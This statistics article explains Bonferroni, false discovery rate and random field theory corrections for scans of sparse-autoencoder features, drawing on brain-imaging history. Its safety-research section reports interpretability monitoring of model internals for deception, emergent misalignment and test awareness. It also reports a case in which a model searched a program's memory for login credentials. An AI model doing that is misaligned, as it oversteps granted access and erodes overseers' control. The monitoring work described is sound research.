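# Random field theory and effective test counts for scans of model neurons and features

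## Why a scan of thousands of features needs a correction

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by looking at its internal activity. A common first step is a scan, in which researchers pick a behaviour, such as deception, compute one statistic for every internal unit, and look for the units with the largest values. A language model has thousands to millions of units, so some will score high by luck even if none is related to deception. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem.

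Brain imaging has the same problem with voxels, the small cubes into which a scanner divides the brain. Neighbouring voxels carry similar signals, so a scan of 100,000 voxels amounts to far fewer than 100,000 separate tests. Random field theory, one of the field's standard corrections, uses the smoothness of the image to count resolution elements, or resels, and sets a threshold for the whole scan from that count. Units in a language model also overlap, and the structure of that overlap determines whether random field theory works for them or another estimate of the effective number of tests works better.

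A *neuron* is one coordinate of a layer's activation vector, the list of numbers that the layer produces at each token (a word or piece of a word). Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often train a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), an auxiliary network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each entry in that dictionary is a *feature*, which some papers call a "latent".

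### The basic scan

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, give about as plain an example as one could want. Their system cuts off a language model's answer as soon as the text turns unsafe, and it needs to know which SAE features to watch. They draw safe and unsafe conversations from public benchmarks, run a model over them, and record every feature's activation at every token. They keep only the largest activation per conversation, which leaves one number per feature per conversation. Feature $j$ then gets the score

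$$s_j = \frac{m_{1j} - m_{0j}}{d_{1j} + d_{0j}}$$

where $m_{1j}$ and $d_{1j}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the feature's numbers over the unsafe conversations, and $m_{0j}$ and $d_{0j}$ are the same for the safe ones. They rank the features by this score and keep the top 32 or so.

This score is an effect size. It measures how far apart the two groups lie, and it carries no information about how many conversations went into it. To judge luck one needs a test statistic, which divides the difference by its standard error. With $n$ conversations on each side,

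$$z_j = \frac{m_{1j} - m_{0j}}{\sqrt{(d_{1j}^2 + d_{0j}^2)/n}}$$

If the two spreads are equal, this simplifies to $z_j = s_j\sqrt{2n}$. With 100 conversations on each side, a score of 0.32 gives a $z$ of 4.5, which would be hard to attribute to chance even in a large scan. With only ten on each side, the same score gives a $z$ of 1.4, which is weak evidence even in a single test.

Fang and colleagues don't need the test statistic for their purpose, because they check the finished detector on benchmarks. It reaches an average F1 score (a balance of precision and recall, out of 100) of 90.8 on user prompts and 84.3 on model responses, which a set of 32 noise features would not do. But these scores are evidence about the set as a whole, and they don't show which of the 32 features contribute to detection.

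### How safety researchers pick features now

A well-known recent scan concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied what changes inside GPT-4o when this happens. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the model's middle layer, ran the model on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning, and selected the 1,000 features whose average activation had increased most.

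Wang and colleagues then ran a causal test called steering, which adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's activations while it writes, to see whether its behaviour changes. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 candidates, adjusted the strength for the promising ones so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent, and ended up with ten features. One of these, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, controls the misalignment most strongly.

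The top 1,000 features were selected by rank, without a significance threshold, so pure noise would also have produced a top 1,000. Averaging the shifts over nine separately fine-tuned models gives some protection against luck, but the nine share a base model and a set of prompts, and therefore some of their noise. Steering provides most of the evidence. Picking the best ten of 1,000 steering results could also favor lucky features, but the chosen features also suppress misalignment when steered in the opposite direction in several fine-tuned models. A feature picked by chance would probably fail that second test.

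Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the exercise on four open-weight models, using SAEs with 131,000 to 262,000 features. They compared a model fine-tuned on subtly harmful advice with a copy fine-tuned on good advice from the same domain, to cancel out shifts caused merely by training on a lot of medical or legal text. For each of three domains, they kept the 200 features with the largest increases. They then read the features' descriptions, chose around 30 per model by hand, and steered with them. About a fifth induced misalignment.

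Vetter and colleagues also steered with 50 features per model drawn at random from the same top-200 pool. In the three models for which they give figures, these features produced coherent misaligned answers at average rates of 0.06% to 0.20%, compared with 2.22% to 4.63% for the hand-picked ones. A place in the top 200 was therefore poor evidence by itself that a feature drives the behaviour, and most of the enrichment came from reading the descriptions. They also found no correlation between a feature's rank and its steering effect, but this result is limited because they steered only features from the top 200, and a correlation is hard to detect without the lower-ranked features.

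The paper reports a permutation test, which shuffles labels to estimate what chance alone would produce. The test gives p < .001 for the difference between hand-picked and random features. It makes a single comparison between two groups of steered features, so it doesn't show whether any one of the 200 was included by chance.

Anthropic publishes a system card, a report of pre-release tests, with each major model, and in its 2026 cards it follows the same practices less formally. The February card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists SAE features among several interpretability tools Anthropic was trying out. In the April card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic goes much further. It starts from transcripts in which the model did something destructive or against the rules, and looks at which features were active at the time. In one, the model searched a running program's memory for login credentials.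 A feature related to security risks and data leaks became active at the first inspection and grew stronger during the memory scan. In another, the model ran a search that was too broad and accidentally found the answer to its task. No worrying features were active while it wrote the query, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the query was an honest mistake. Features for cheating and privileged information became active once the answer appeared.

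Anthropic chose candidate features for its causal tests based on their descriptions, then steered with them. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the card's methods, it also used gradient attributions, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a given output. Both methods avoid the ranking problem. Like Vetter and colleagues, Anthropic had trouble connecting activation shifts to effects. It found no clear correlation between a feature's effect under steering and how much its activation changed over post-training.

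By June the monitoring had become automated. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has a section on automated monitoring of internal activations, which covers the model's unspoken awareness of misbehaviour and of being tested. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, flagging starts from behaviour instead. Behavioural monitoring first picks out the worrying transcripts. An investigator built on Claude then reads them with the help of a natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into an English sentence, and people review the clusters of findings. This method computes no statistic for each feature, so there is no threshold to correct. Anthropic had used the same pipeline for Claude Opus 5 in July. The contents list in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows that the November card for those models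 again has a section on the model's internals.

Ranking features and then testing them by steering is reasonable when both the steering and the grading of behaviour are easy. It is less useful when the claim is about activation itself. If a "concealment" feature activates while a model writes a suspicious line, the strength of that evidence depends on how often some feature with an equally damning name activates in harmless text. A dictionary of a million features contains many such names, so claims of this kind need an estimate of what chance would produce.

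### Error rates for a whole scan

The *p-value* of a statistic is the probability of getting a value at least that large if the feature has no connection to the behaviour. A one-sided test counts only increases, while a two-sided test also counts decreases. The one-sided test is the natural choice when looking for features that activate with deception. Setting a threshold $u$ on the statistic is equivalent to setting a limit $p$ on the p-value of each test.

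Take an SAE with 16,384 features, a common size, and suppose that none of them has anything to do with the behaviour. Suppose also, for now, that their statistics are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. A one-sided test at the customary 5% level has a threshold of 1.64 and lets through $0.05 \times 16{,}384 \approx 819$ features, all of them false finds. Stricter levels do better, but slowly:

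| Level per test | One-sided threshold $u$ | Expected false finds | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.64 | 819 | nearly 1 |
| 0.001 | 3.09 | 16 | nearly 1 |
| 0.0001 | 3.72 | 1.6 | 0.81 |
| 0.00000305 | 4.52 | 0.05 | 0.049 |

The same arithmetic shows that a high rank is weak evidence of a real effect. In half of such pure-noise scans, the top feature scores above 3.93. The 32nd-ranked feature scores about 2.89, which would give a p-value of 0.002 in a study of one feature.

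The last column of the table is the *family-wise error rate* (FWER), the probability of at least one false find in the whole scan. The simplest way to keep it at or below a chosen $\alpha$ is the *Bonferroni correction*, which tests each of the $M$ features at level $\alpha/M$. This works because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, whether or not the features are independent. For 16,384 features and $\alpha = 0.05$, the level is about 3 in a million, which gives the threshold of 4.52 (or 4.67 for a two-sided test). The *Šidák correction* uses $1-(1-\alpha)^{1/M}$ instead, which is exact for independent tests. Its threshold here also rounds to 4.52, so the choice hardly matters in practice. The threshold grows slowly with the size of the dictionary, and for the 2.1 million features of Wang and colleagues it would be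 5.46.

A researcher who wants a shortlist for steering may accept a few false finds. The *false discovery rate* (FDR) is better suited to that purpose. It is the expected share of false finds among all finds, counted as zero when there are none. Suppose 100 of the 16,384 features track the behaviour, and all 100 pass the uncorrected 5% threshold. About 814 of the others also pass by chance, so 89% of the list is false. An FDR procedure sets the threshold so that this share stays, on average, below a chosen limit such as 10%.

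In brain imaging, the best-known example of this problem is a 2009 study in which Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead Atlantic salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. At an uncorrected level of 0.001, 16 of 8,064 voxels appeared to respond, and a few of them formed a cluster in the salmon's tiny brain cavity. None remained significant after correction for either FWER or FDR. The 0.001 level looks strict, and many imaging papers of the time used it without correction, but it would also let through about 16 features in the 16,384-feature example.

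### The effective number of tests

Bonferroni is valid under any dependence between features, but it can be stricter than necessary. Suppose the 16,384 features are really 4,096 distinct ones, each present in four identical copies. All four copies give the same result, so the scan contains only 4,096 distinct tests, and a threshold of 4.21 would be enough instead of Bonferroni's 4.52. The higher threshold misses any real feature with a statistic between those values, with no benefit in return.

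Real features are seldom exact copies, and the *effective number of tests*, $M_{\text{eff}}$, extends the idea to partial overlap. For $M$ independent tests, each at level $p$, the chance of no false find is $(1-p)^M$, so the FWER is $1-(1-p)^M$. Setting this equal to $\alpha$ and solving for $M$ gives $\log(1-\alpha)/\log(1-p)$. Now take the correlated scan as it actually is, and let $p^*$ be the level per test that gives the whole scan an FWER of exactly $\alpha$. Then

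$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\log(1-\alpha)}{\log(1-p^*)}$$

which is the number of independent tests that would need the same threshold. If it turned out that a threshold of 4.00 was enough for the 16,384 features, then $p^*$ would be 0.0000317 and $M_{\text{eff}}$ would be about 1,620. Cutting the count tenfold, in other words, lowers the threshold by only half a unit. That is worth having for features near the line, though it won't rescue a weak scan.

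Correlation lowers $M_{\text{eff}}$ by making false finds come in clumps. Let $V$ be the number of false finds in a scan. Its average is $Mp$ however the features are correlated, since averages add up regardless. But the average is also the chance of having any false finds, times the typical number when there are some, which rearranges to

$$P(V \ge 1) = \frac{Mp}{E[V \mid V \ge 1]}$$

At the Bonferroni threshold, the expected number of false finds is 0.05. If false finds come in groups of four, as with the quadruplicate features, the true FWER is 0.0125, a quarter of what the researcher was willing to accept.

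Features' test results are correlated because the scan tests every feature on the same prompts. If the labels were assigned at random, the correlation between two features' statistics would equal the correlation between their activations across those prompts. Two features that activate on the same texts therefore tend to produce false positives together. Features that never activate also lower the effective test count, because they can't produce a false positive. Vetter and colleagues found that only 7% to 27% of SAE features showed any change in activation on their 44 prompts.

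$M_{\text{eff}}$ can exceed the number of features when the tests are one-sided and their statistics are negatively correlated. False positives then occur together less often, so more scans contain at least one. Bonferroni's inequality limits the excess to 2.6% when $\alpha$ is 0.05, so $M_{\text{eff}}$ is at most 16,808 in the running example.

$M_{\text{eff}}$ depends on the prompts and on $\alpha$, so it isn't a fixed property of a dictionary. If two normally distributed statistics have a correlation of 0.8, then when one exceeds 1.64 by chance, the other also does about half the time. At a threshold of 4.52, this falls to about one time in nine. Moderate correlation therefore reduces the effective count much less at the strict thresholds a large scan needs than at lenient ones, and a count calculated at one error level can be too low for a stricter one.

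## How random field theory turns smoothness into a threshold

Brain-imaging researchers had to set thresholds for correlated tests decades before anyone scanned the features of a language model. Positron emission tomography (PET), which maps blood flow in the brain, produces images of several hundred thousand voxels, and blurring in the scanner and the image reconstruction correlates the values of neighbouring voxels. In *A Three-Dimensional Statistical Analysis for CBF Activation Studies in Human Brain*, Worsley, Evans and colleagues (1992) derived a threshold directly from the amount of blur, without estimating $M_{\text{eff}}$. $M_{\text{eff}}$ can be calculated from that threshold, and it is several times the number of resels.

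### The statistic image as a random field

The method starts with scans of each subject under two conditions. Researchers subtract one image from the other, average the differences over subjects, and divide by the standard error, which gives one test statistic per voxel. In one of the studies that Worsley and colleagues analysed, the two conditions were a warm probe and a painfully hot probe on the forearm. The search region covered 1,090 cubic centimetres of brain in about 300,000 voxels, for which a Bonferroni correction would require a one-sided threshold of 5.10.

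To do better, they treated the image as a sample from a *random field*, a random function with a value at every point of a continuous space. A field is Gaussian if its values at any set of points have a joint normal distribution. If there is no activation, the statistic image should look like a Gaussian field with mean 0, variance 1 and the same smoothness throughout. Such a scan has a false find exactly when its largest statistic exceeds the threshold $u$, so the FWER is $P(\max T > u)$. They then had to work out how high the peaks of such a field usually get.

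### From gradients to resels

In a smooth image the statistic changes little from one voxel to the next, so its gradient is usually small. Worsley and colleagues therefore measured roughness in each direction by the variance of the gradient, $\lambda = \text{Var}(\partial T/\partial x)$.

FWHM expresses the same quantity as a length. Start with white noise, which has an independent value at every point, and blur it with a Gaussian kernel whose width at half its peak height is FWHM. The result has

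$$\lambda = \frac{4\ln 2}{\text{FWHM}^2} \qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{FWHM} = \sqrt{\frac{4\ln 2}{\lambda}}$$

To estimate $\lambda$, Worsley and colleagues first subtracted the average image from each subject's image, so that real activation wouldn't count as roughness. They then took differences between adjacent voxels and pooled their variance over the whole search region. In the left-right direction the variance was 0.754 per square centimetre, which gives a FWHM of 19.2 mm. This is close to the nominal resolution of 20 mm, so the formula worked well in that direction.

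The nominal vertical resolution was 6 mm, but the estimate from the gradients was 7.4 mm because interpolating the scanner's 15 recorded planes to fill 80 had added smoothness. Smoothness therefore has to be estimated from the data. This also applies when researchers smooth images themselves. NISOx's *FWHM & RESEL details for SPM and FSL*, a guide to two widely used imaging packages, says the relevant FWHM is that of the resulting image, which also includes any smoothness present before.

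The number of resels is the search volume divided by the product of the widths:

$$R = \frac{V}{\text{FWHM}_x \times \text{FWHM}_y \times \text{FWHM}_z}$$

With a corrected vertical width of 7.6 mm, the pain study had about 360 resels. Cutting the same image into smaller voxels would raise the voxel count but leave the resel count unchanged.

FWHM also determines how strongly nearby points correlate. For a Gaussian kernel, two points a distance $d$ apart have a correlation of $4^{-(d/\text{FWHM})^2}$. The correlation is 0.99 at a tenth of a FWHM and 0.25 at a full FWHM.

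### Counting the regions above the threshold

Now cut the image at a height $u$ and keep only the points above it. In two dimensions, the Euler characteristic of what remains is the number of separate regions minus the number of holes in them. A solid disc counts as 1 and a ring as 0. Holes disappear as $u$ rises, and then the Euler characteristic is simply the number of regions. Close to the top of the image at most one region is left, so the Euler characteristic is 1 if the maximum exceeds $u$ and 0 if it doesn't. At high thresholds, its average over many noise images is therefore close to the probability of at least one false find:

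$$P(\max T > u) \approx E[\chi_u]$$

Counting peaks directly would be more natural, but nobody had a simple formula for their expected number. For the Euler characteristic, the mathematician Robert Adler had derived an exact expectation that holds at every threshold, apart from effects at the edge of the search region. In two dimensions its leading term is

$$E[\chi_u] \approx R\,(4\ln 2)\,(2\pi)^{-3/2}\,u\,e^{-u^2/2}$$

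and in three dimensions it is $R\,(4\ln 2)^{3/2}(2\pi)^{-2}(u^2-1)\,e^{-u^2/2}$. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for $u$ gives the threshold. For the 360 resels of the pain study this is about 4.4, well below Bonferroni's 5.10. The largest statistic in the hot-minus-warm comparison was 4.99. It passes the random field threshold, with a corrected p-value of 0.004, and would have failed Bonferroni.

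### A worked image

Phillips, in *Multiple comparison problem & levels of inference*, a set of course slides, uses an image of 100 × 100 pixels with a FWHM of 10 pixels. It has $10 \times 10 = 100$ resels, and the two-dimensional formula becomes $E[\chi_u] = 17.6\,u\,e^{-u^2/2}$:

| One-sided threshold $u$ | Expected Euler characteristic |
|---|---|
| 2.50 | 1.93 |
| 3.00 | 0.59 |
| 3.29 | 0.26 |
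| 3.50 | 0.13 |
| 3.79 | 0.050 |
| 4.42 | 0.0045 |

The threshold is 3.79, which Phillips rounds to 3.8. Bonferroni correction for all 10,000 pixels would require 4.42, which is too strict. The table shows that this lowers the chance of a false find to about 0.5%, a tenth of the rate the researcher had accepted. Treating the 100 resels as 100 independent tests makes the threshold too low. Bonferroni then gives 3.29, where the expected number of false regions is 0.26, so nearly a quarter of pure-noise images would contain at least one.

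The leading term leaves out the edges of the image. A region that is still rising where the image stops has no complete peak inside it, but it can exceed the threshold all the same. The full formula, which Chung (2007), in *Introduction to Random fields*, sets out for any number of dimensions, adds terms for lower-dimensional parts of the search region:

$$E[\chi_u] = \sum_{d=0}^{D} R_d\,\rho_d(u)$$

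Here $R_d$ measures the $d$-dimensional size of the region in units of FWHM, and $\rho_d(u)$ depends only on the threshold. For a square 10 FWHM on each side, $R_2$ is the area, 100. $R_1$ is half the perimeter, 20, and $R_0$ is 1. Their multipliers are

$$\rho_1(u) = \frac{(4\ln 2)^{1/2}}{2\pi}\,e^{-u^2/2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \rho_0(u) = 1-\Phi(u)$$

where $1-\Phi(u)$ is the ordinary one-sided p-value of a single test. At 3.79 the perimeter adds 0.004 to the expected count and the last term adds less than 0.0001. Including both raises the threshold to 3.82.

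The correction is small here because the image is much wider than its FWHM. It matters far more for small or thin regions, as Phillips's list of brain structures shows. The head of the caudate, deep in the brain, has a volume of only 0.65 resels. Its three-dimensional leading term never exceeds 0.034, so that term alone can't give a 5% threshold. With the lower-dimensional terms, the threshold is 3.02. Phillips also lists a shell 4 mm thick, which has a fifth of the brain's volume but a very large surface. Its threshold is 4.04, not far below the 4.23 for the whole brain.

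### A resel is not an independent test

A single test has a one-sided p-value of 0.000074 at a threshold of 3.79. Dividing 0.05 by this gives 675, so the smoothed image acts like about 680 independent tests, nearly seven for every resel. (The logarithmic definition of $M_{\text{eff}}$ gives 690, because it treats 0.05 as an exact probability where the random field formula treats it as an expected count.)

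*Thresholding with Random Field Theory*, an MRC CBU tutorial by Matthew Brett, illustrates the difference with a 128 × 128 grid of random numbers, 16,384 in all, which matches the SAE in the earlier examples. Brett first divides the grid into 8 × 8 blocks and replaces each number with its block's average, rescaled to have variance 1. This leaves exactly 256 independent values, so Bonferroni on 256 tests gives the right threshold, 3.55. Brett then smooths the original numbers with a Gaussian kernel whose FWHM is 8. The smoothed image also has 256 resels, but its threshold is 4.06, which corresponds to about 2,000 independent tests.

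Each block has fixed borders and a single value, whereas the smoothed image changes continuously and can peak anywhere. Two points on opposite sides of a resel have a correlation of only 0.25. Noise therefore has several chances to produce a high value within one resel.

The number of chances follows from the formulas. At high thresholds the one-sided p-value of a single test is approximately

$$p(u) \approx \frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

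In $D$ dimensions, the leading term of the expected Euler characteristic is close to

$$E[\chi_u] \approx R\,(4\ln 2)^{D/2}\,(2\pi)^{-(D+1)/2}\,u^{D-1}\,e^{-u^2/2}$$

$M_{\text{eff}}$ independent tests would produce $M_{\text{eff}} \times p(u)$ false finds on average. Setting this equal to $E[\chi_u]$, the exponentials cancel and

$$M_{\text{eff}} \approx R\left(u\sqrt{\frac{4\ln 2}{2\pi}}\right)^{D} = R\,(0.664\,u)^D$$

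For the 100-resel image this gives 635, about 6% below the direct calculation, because the approximation for $p(u)$ is slightly too high. The multiplier is larger in three dimensions. At the pain study's threshold of 4.4 it is about 25, so the study's 360 resels are equivalent to about 9,000 tests.

As with correlated features, the equivalent number of independent tests rises with the threshold. The 100-resel image is equivalent to 680 tests at an error rate of 5% and about 1,040 at 0.1%, where the threshold is 4.76. Nichols and Hayasaka (2003) compare thresholding methods in *Controlling the familywise error rate in functional neuroimaging* and warn that looking for such an equivalent number has limits.

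### The three-grid-step rule

Suppose the image has $N$ grid points, and measure FWHM in grid steps, so that $R = N/\text{FWHM}^D$. Then

$$M_{\text{eff}} \approx N\left(\frac{0.664\,u}{\text{FWHM}}\right)^D$$

If FWHM is less than $0.664\,u$, this exceeds $N$, and the random field threshold is higher than Bonferroni's. The break-even point is the same in any number of dimensions. At a threshold of 4.42 it is 2.9 grid steps, and using the exact p-value moves it to 3.0 in two dimensions. The next table gives the leading-term results for the 100 × 100 image at different amounts of smoothing:

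| FWHM (pixels) | Correlation of adjacent pixels | Resels | One-sided threshold | Equivalent tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.997 | 25 | 3.37 | 135 |
| 10 | 0.986 | 100 | 3.79 | 675 |
| 5 | 0.946 | 400 | 4.17 | 3,200 |
| 3 | 0.857 | 1,111 | 4.42 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 0.707 | 2,500 | 4.61 | 24,000 |

Adjacent pixels need a correlation of about 0.86 before the method gains anything over Bonferroni. Even at a correlation of 0.7, the method is stricter than Bonferroni, which makes no allowance for correlation.

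The last row can't be a true effective number, since 10,000 tests can act like at most 10,260 at this error rate. The number is too high because the formula applies to a continuous field. Dividing $N$ by $M_{\text{eff}}$ gives the average number of grid points in a false region. At a FWHM of 10 this is about 15 pixels, or a patch roughly four pixels across. At a FWHM of 2 the average region is smaller than one pixel, so many of the continuous field's peaks fall between grid points, where the scan has no test. The formula still counts these peaks, which reduces power but doesn't add false finds. A researcher can avoid this loss by using the lower of the two thresholds.

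Imaging researchers use the same rule of thumb. NISOx advises them to check the estimated FWHM of every analysis, because random field results can be very inaccurate when the FWHM is below 3 voxels in any direction.

### What the threshold depends on

The derivation requires a smooth field, a grid fine enough to catch its peaks, a Gaussian distribution and a correct estimate of the smoothness. The three-step rule is meant to make the grid fine enough. The Gaussian condition is harder to check because it concerns the extreme tail. A Gaussian value exceeds a threshold of 4.4 with a probability of about five in a million, and a distribution can look Gaussian almost everywhere but still give the wrong probability that far into the tail.

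Worsley and colleagues tested the whole procedure on images that should contain no signal. Eight volunteers had been scanned twice with the warm probe, so the difference between the two scans was noise. The researchers made 70 noise images by reversing the sign of four subjects' differences and averaging all eight, once for each way of choosing the four. At nominal error rates of 10%, 5% and 1%, the largest statistic exceeded the threshold in 10.0%, 5.7% and 1.4% of the images. The agreement is close, but only seven of the 70 images are statistically independent because they all come from the same eight people, so the test could have missed a moderate error in the formula.

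The same 70 images did expose a problem with a second version of the statistic. In the main analysis, Worsley and colleagues had divided by one standard deviation pooled over the whole brain, which they could estimate very precisely. When they instead used each voxel's own standard deviation, estimated from eight subjects, and converted the t-statistics to normal scores, the false positive rates were 28.6%, 14.3% and 2.9%, nearly three times the intended rate at every level. They suspected that the individual images weren't Gaussian enough. Worsley soon derived exact formulas for fields of t-statistics, which later software adopted.

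Brett's tutorial gives an example with only 10 degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of independent observations left for estimating the noise). A peak with a normal score of 4.37 had a corrected p-value of 0.068 under the Gaussian formula and 0.280 under the formula for t-statistics. MRC CBU recommends the t-statistic formula below about 40 degrees of freedom, which would include a feature scan with ten prompts per side.

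With the right formula, random field theory still controls false positives in small samples, but the threshold is much higher. *Random field theory-based p-values* (Ostwald, Schneider and colleagues, 2018) documents how the imaging package SPM carries out the method, using a study with 15 degrees of freedom. The image had 161,103 voxels, a FWHM of about 6 voxels in each direction and 704.6 resels. If the statistics had been Gaussian, the threshold would have been about 4.56, which is what about 20,000 independent tests would require. The actual threshold was a t-statistic of 7.94, whose one-sided p-value is about 5 in ten million. That corresponds to roughly 100,000 independent tests, so the small sample removed most of the gain from smoothness.

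A t-statistic divides by an estimated standard deviation. With few subjects, this estimate sometimes comes close to zero by chance, which produces a tall, narrow spike in the statistic. Such spikes can easily fall between grid points, where the scan misses them. The continuous formula includes them anyway, so it overstates the chance of a false positive.

### The record for single voxels

Nichols and Hayasaka compared Bonferroni, random field and permutation thresholds on simulated and real t-statistic images. Permutation, which makes few assumptions and served as their benchmark, improved substantially on random field theory when smoothness or degrees of freedom were low. More elaborate variants of Bonferroni, such as Hochberg's procedure, improved little on Bonferroni.

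Phillips lists thresholds for ten real imaging studies, which show the same weakness. These are five of them:

| Study | Permutation | Bonferroni | Random field | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain: anticipation | 5.05 | 6.05 | 5.87 | 22 |
| Emotional pictures | 7.15 | 8.41 | 8.48 | 12 |
| Item recognition | 7.67 | 9.80 | 9.87 | 11 |
| Location switching | 5.83 | 9.07 | 11.17 | 9 |
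| Verbal fluency | 10.14 | 42.59 | 4701.32 | 4 |

The random field threshold was higher than Bonferroni's in all eight studies with 12 or fewer degrees of freedom, and slightly lower in the two with 22. In one study it was 4,701, which is too high to be useful in practice. Permutation gave the lowest threshold in all ten studies. In the item-recognition study, which had 12 subjects, permutation found 58 significant voxels, while the other two methods each found five.

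These comparisons mostly concern power. The best evidence on false positives comes from *Cluster failure* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2016), which reports 3 million analyses of functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) data from people who weren't performing any task. For single voxels, the standard methods in three major packages kept the error rate at or below the intended 5%, often well below. The random field threshold for peak height is therefore conservative on real brain data. This is the result that matters most for a scan of features, which also looks for individual large values.

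### The record for clusters

*Cluster failure* became famous for a different result, about tests of clusters. Most researchers test clusters because single-voxel tests with FWER control have low power. They first apply a lenient threshold to each voxel, called the cluster-defining threshold, and then test whether any connected region above it is larger than chance would produce. Random field theory also provides a formula for the size of such regions.

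*Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2015), an earlier version of the study, describes the design in detail. Eklund and colleagues took resting-state scans of 396 healthy volunteers from Beijing and Cambridge and analysed them as if the volunteers had been following a schedule of tasks, for example ten seconds of activity and ten of rest. Since there was no task, any significant result was a false positive. They drew random samples of 20 or 40 people and either compared two halves of the sample or tested the whole sample for activation. They ran 1,000 such analyses for each combination of settings and counted how often the software reported anything significant.

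With a cluster-defining threshold of p = 0.01, the family-wise error rate reached 60% instead of the intended 5%. At p = 0.001, it was much closer to 5% but usually above it. FLAME1, an option in the FSL package, was an exception, with an error rate often below 5%. Eklund and colleagues also tested the popular informal rule of accepting any cluster of at least ten voxels above p = 0.001. Except with FLAME1, this rule produced a false positive in 50% to 90% of analyses.

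The formula for cluster size requires two assumptions that the formula for peak height doesn't. The first is that smoothness is the same throughout the brain, which is false. The second is that correlation falls off with distance along a Gaussian curve. Eklund and colleagues measured the correlation at distances from 1 to 20 mm and found a much longer tail than a Gaussian has. Distant voxels were still somewhat correlated, so chance produced larger clusters than the formula predicts.

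A peak's height depends mainly on how the field behaves close to the peak, which the variance of the gradient captures. A cluster above a lenient threshold extends much further, so the long tail of the correlations affects it more. This probably explains why the stricter cluster-defining threshold, which leaves smaller clusters, worked better. A good estimate of local smoothness therefore doesn't guarantee a good model of the correlations as a whole.

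### Replies and corrections

Guillaume Flandin and Karl Friston, who had helped develop SPM, replied in *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* (2017). They agreed that the peak-height test was sound and argued that the cluster test fails only when the cluster-defining threshold is too low. They considered this a known limitation, since the formula relies on approximations for high thresholds. In a commentary on *Cluster failure*, Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) pointed out that Eklund and colleagues had used only the default voxel size of 2 mm. Analysts choose a voxel size when they resample each brain to a common grid before combining subjects, and random field results depend heavily on that choice.

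Other critics objected that the pretend tasks were unrealistic, or that giving every volunteer the same schedule could pick up real activity that happened to match it. Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols tested both objections in *Cluster failure revisited* (2018) by adding one design with two pretend tasks and longer rests, and another in which the order and timing differed for each person. Neither design lowered the error rates, and the randomised one did slightly worse, if anything. In the Beijing data, the parametric methods still had trouble at the strict cluster-defining threshold of 0.001, which counts against Flandin and Friston's view that only lenient thresholds cause failures.

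The original study had also found that permutation gave too many false positives in some one-sample tests, which ask whether a single group shows activation. Eklund and colleagues traced these to artifacts from sources such as breathing and heartbeat, which are similar across people and so look like a shared response. Removing the artifacts and using two-sided tests brought permutation's false positive rate back to 5%, although one dataset required retraining the cleaning tool on its own scans. The same cleaning did not fix FSL's standard parametric test.

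A stricter corrected significance level also gave much less protection against the problem than it should have. In 18,000 cluster analyses with that test, moving from a 5% level to a 1% level should have cut false positives to a fifth of their number, but it cut them only to 69%. A corrected p-value of 0.01 was therefore much weaker evidence than it appeared, and the formula's error grew towards the tail.

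The 2016 article suggested that its findings cast doubt on some 40,000 fMRI papers, and the press repeated the number. That figure was an estimate of the size of the entire fMRI literature. *Errata for Cluster failure* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2016) replaced the two sentences that gave this impression. The journal first declined the correction because it concerned interpretation rather than fact, but later published it. Nichols roughly estimated how many papers were affected. About 15,000 had used corrected cluster tests, and around 3,500 of those had used a cluster-defining threshold of 0.01 or a more lenient one. He argued that even in these papers, a very strong effect would probably survive a better analysis. He also estimated that another 13,000 papers had not corrected for multiple testing.

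## Why a list of neurons or features has no resels

A resel count requires a space in which neighbouring tests give similar results. Voxels have such a space, because each voxel's number gives its position. Counting from zero in a grid of 100 × 100 × 50 voxels, number 234,567 is in column 67 and row 45 of slice 23, and the voxels around it have nearly the same blood flow.

Features have no such positions. In the notation of Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, an SAE rebuilds each activation vector as

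$$\hat{x} = \sum_i f_i d_i + b$$

where $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, $d_i$ is its direction and $b$ is a constant vector. A sum has the same value in any order, so shuffling the dictionary gives the same autoencoder with different numbers on its features. The same is true of neurons. Swapping two neurons in a feed-forward layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's output unchanged.

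A FWHM computed along the list gives a threshold that depends on the order of the features. Take the earlier example of 4,096 distinct features in four identical copies each, for which the correct one-sided threshold is 4.21. If the copies are scattered at random through the list, adjacent features are almost always unrelated, and the difference between their statistics has a variance of 2. This gives a FWHM of 1.2 steps, and the one-dimensional random field formula gives a threshold of 4.73. If each feature sits next to its copies, three differences in four are zero and the average variance is 0.5. The FWHM doubles to 2.4 steps and the threshold drops to 4.59. Both lists contain the same tests, so they have the same largest statistic and the same chance of a false positive at any given threshold.

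Sorting the list by the statistics themselves is an extreme case. With 16,384 independent features, the sorted values form an almost perfectly smooth curve, and the resulting threshold is about 3.3. On average, about eight features exceed that threshold in a scan of pure noise.

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) argue that interpretability should borrow methods from neuroscience. They ask, for example, whether representations of deception sit in particular parts of a network or are spread throughout it. That question makes sense for layers or circuits, but within one layer's list of features, "nearby" has no meaning until someone defines a distance.

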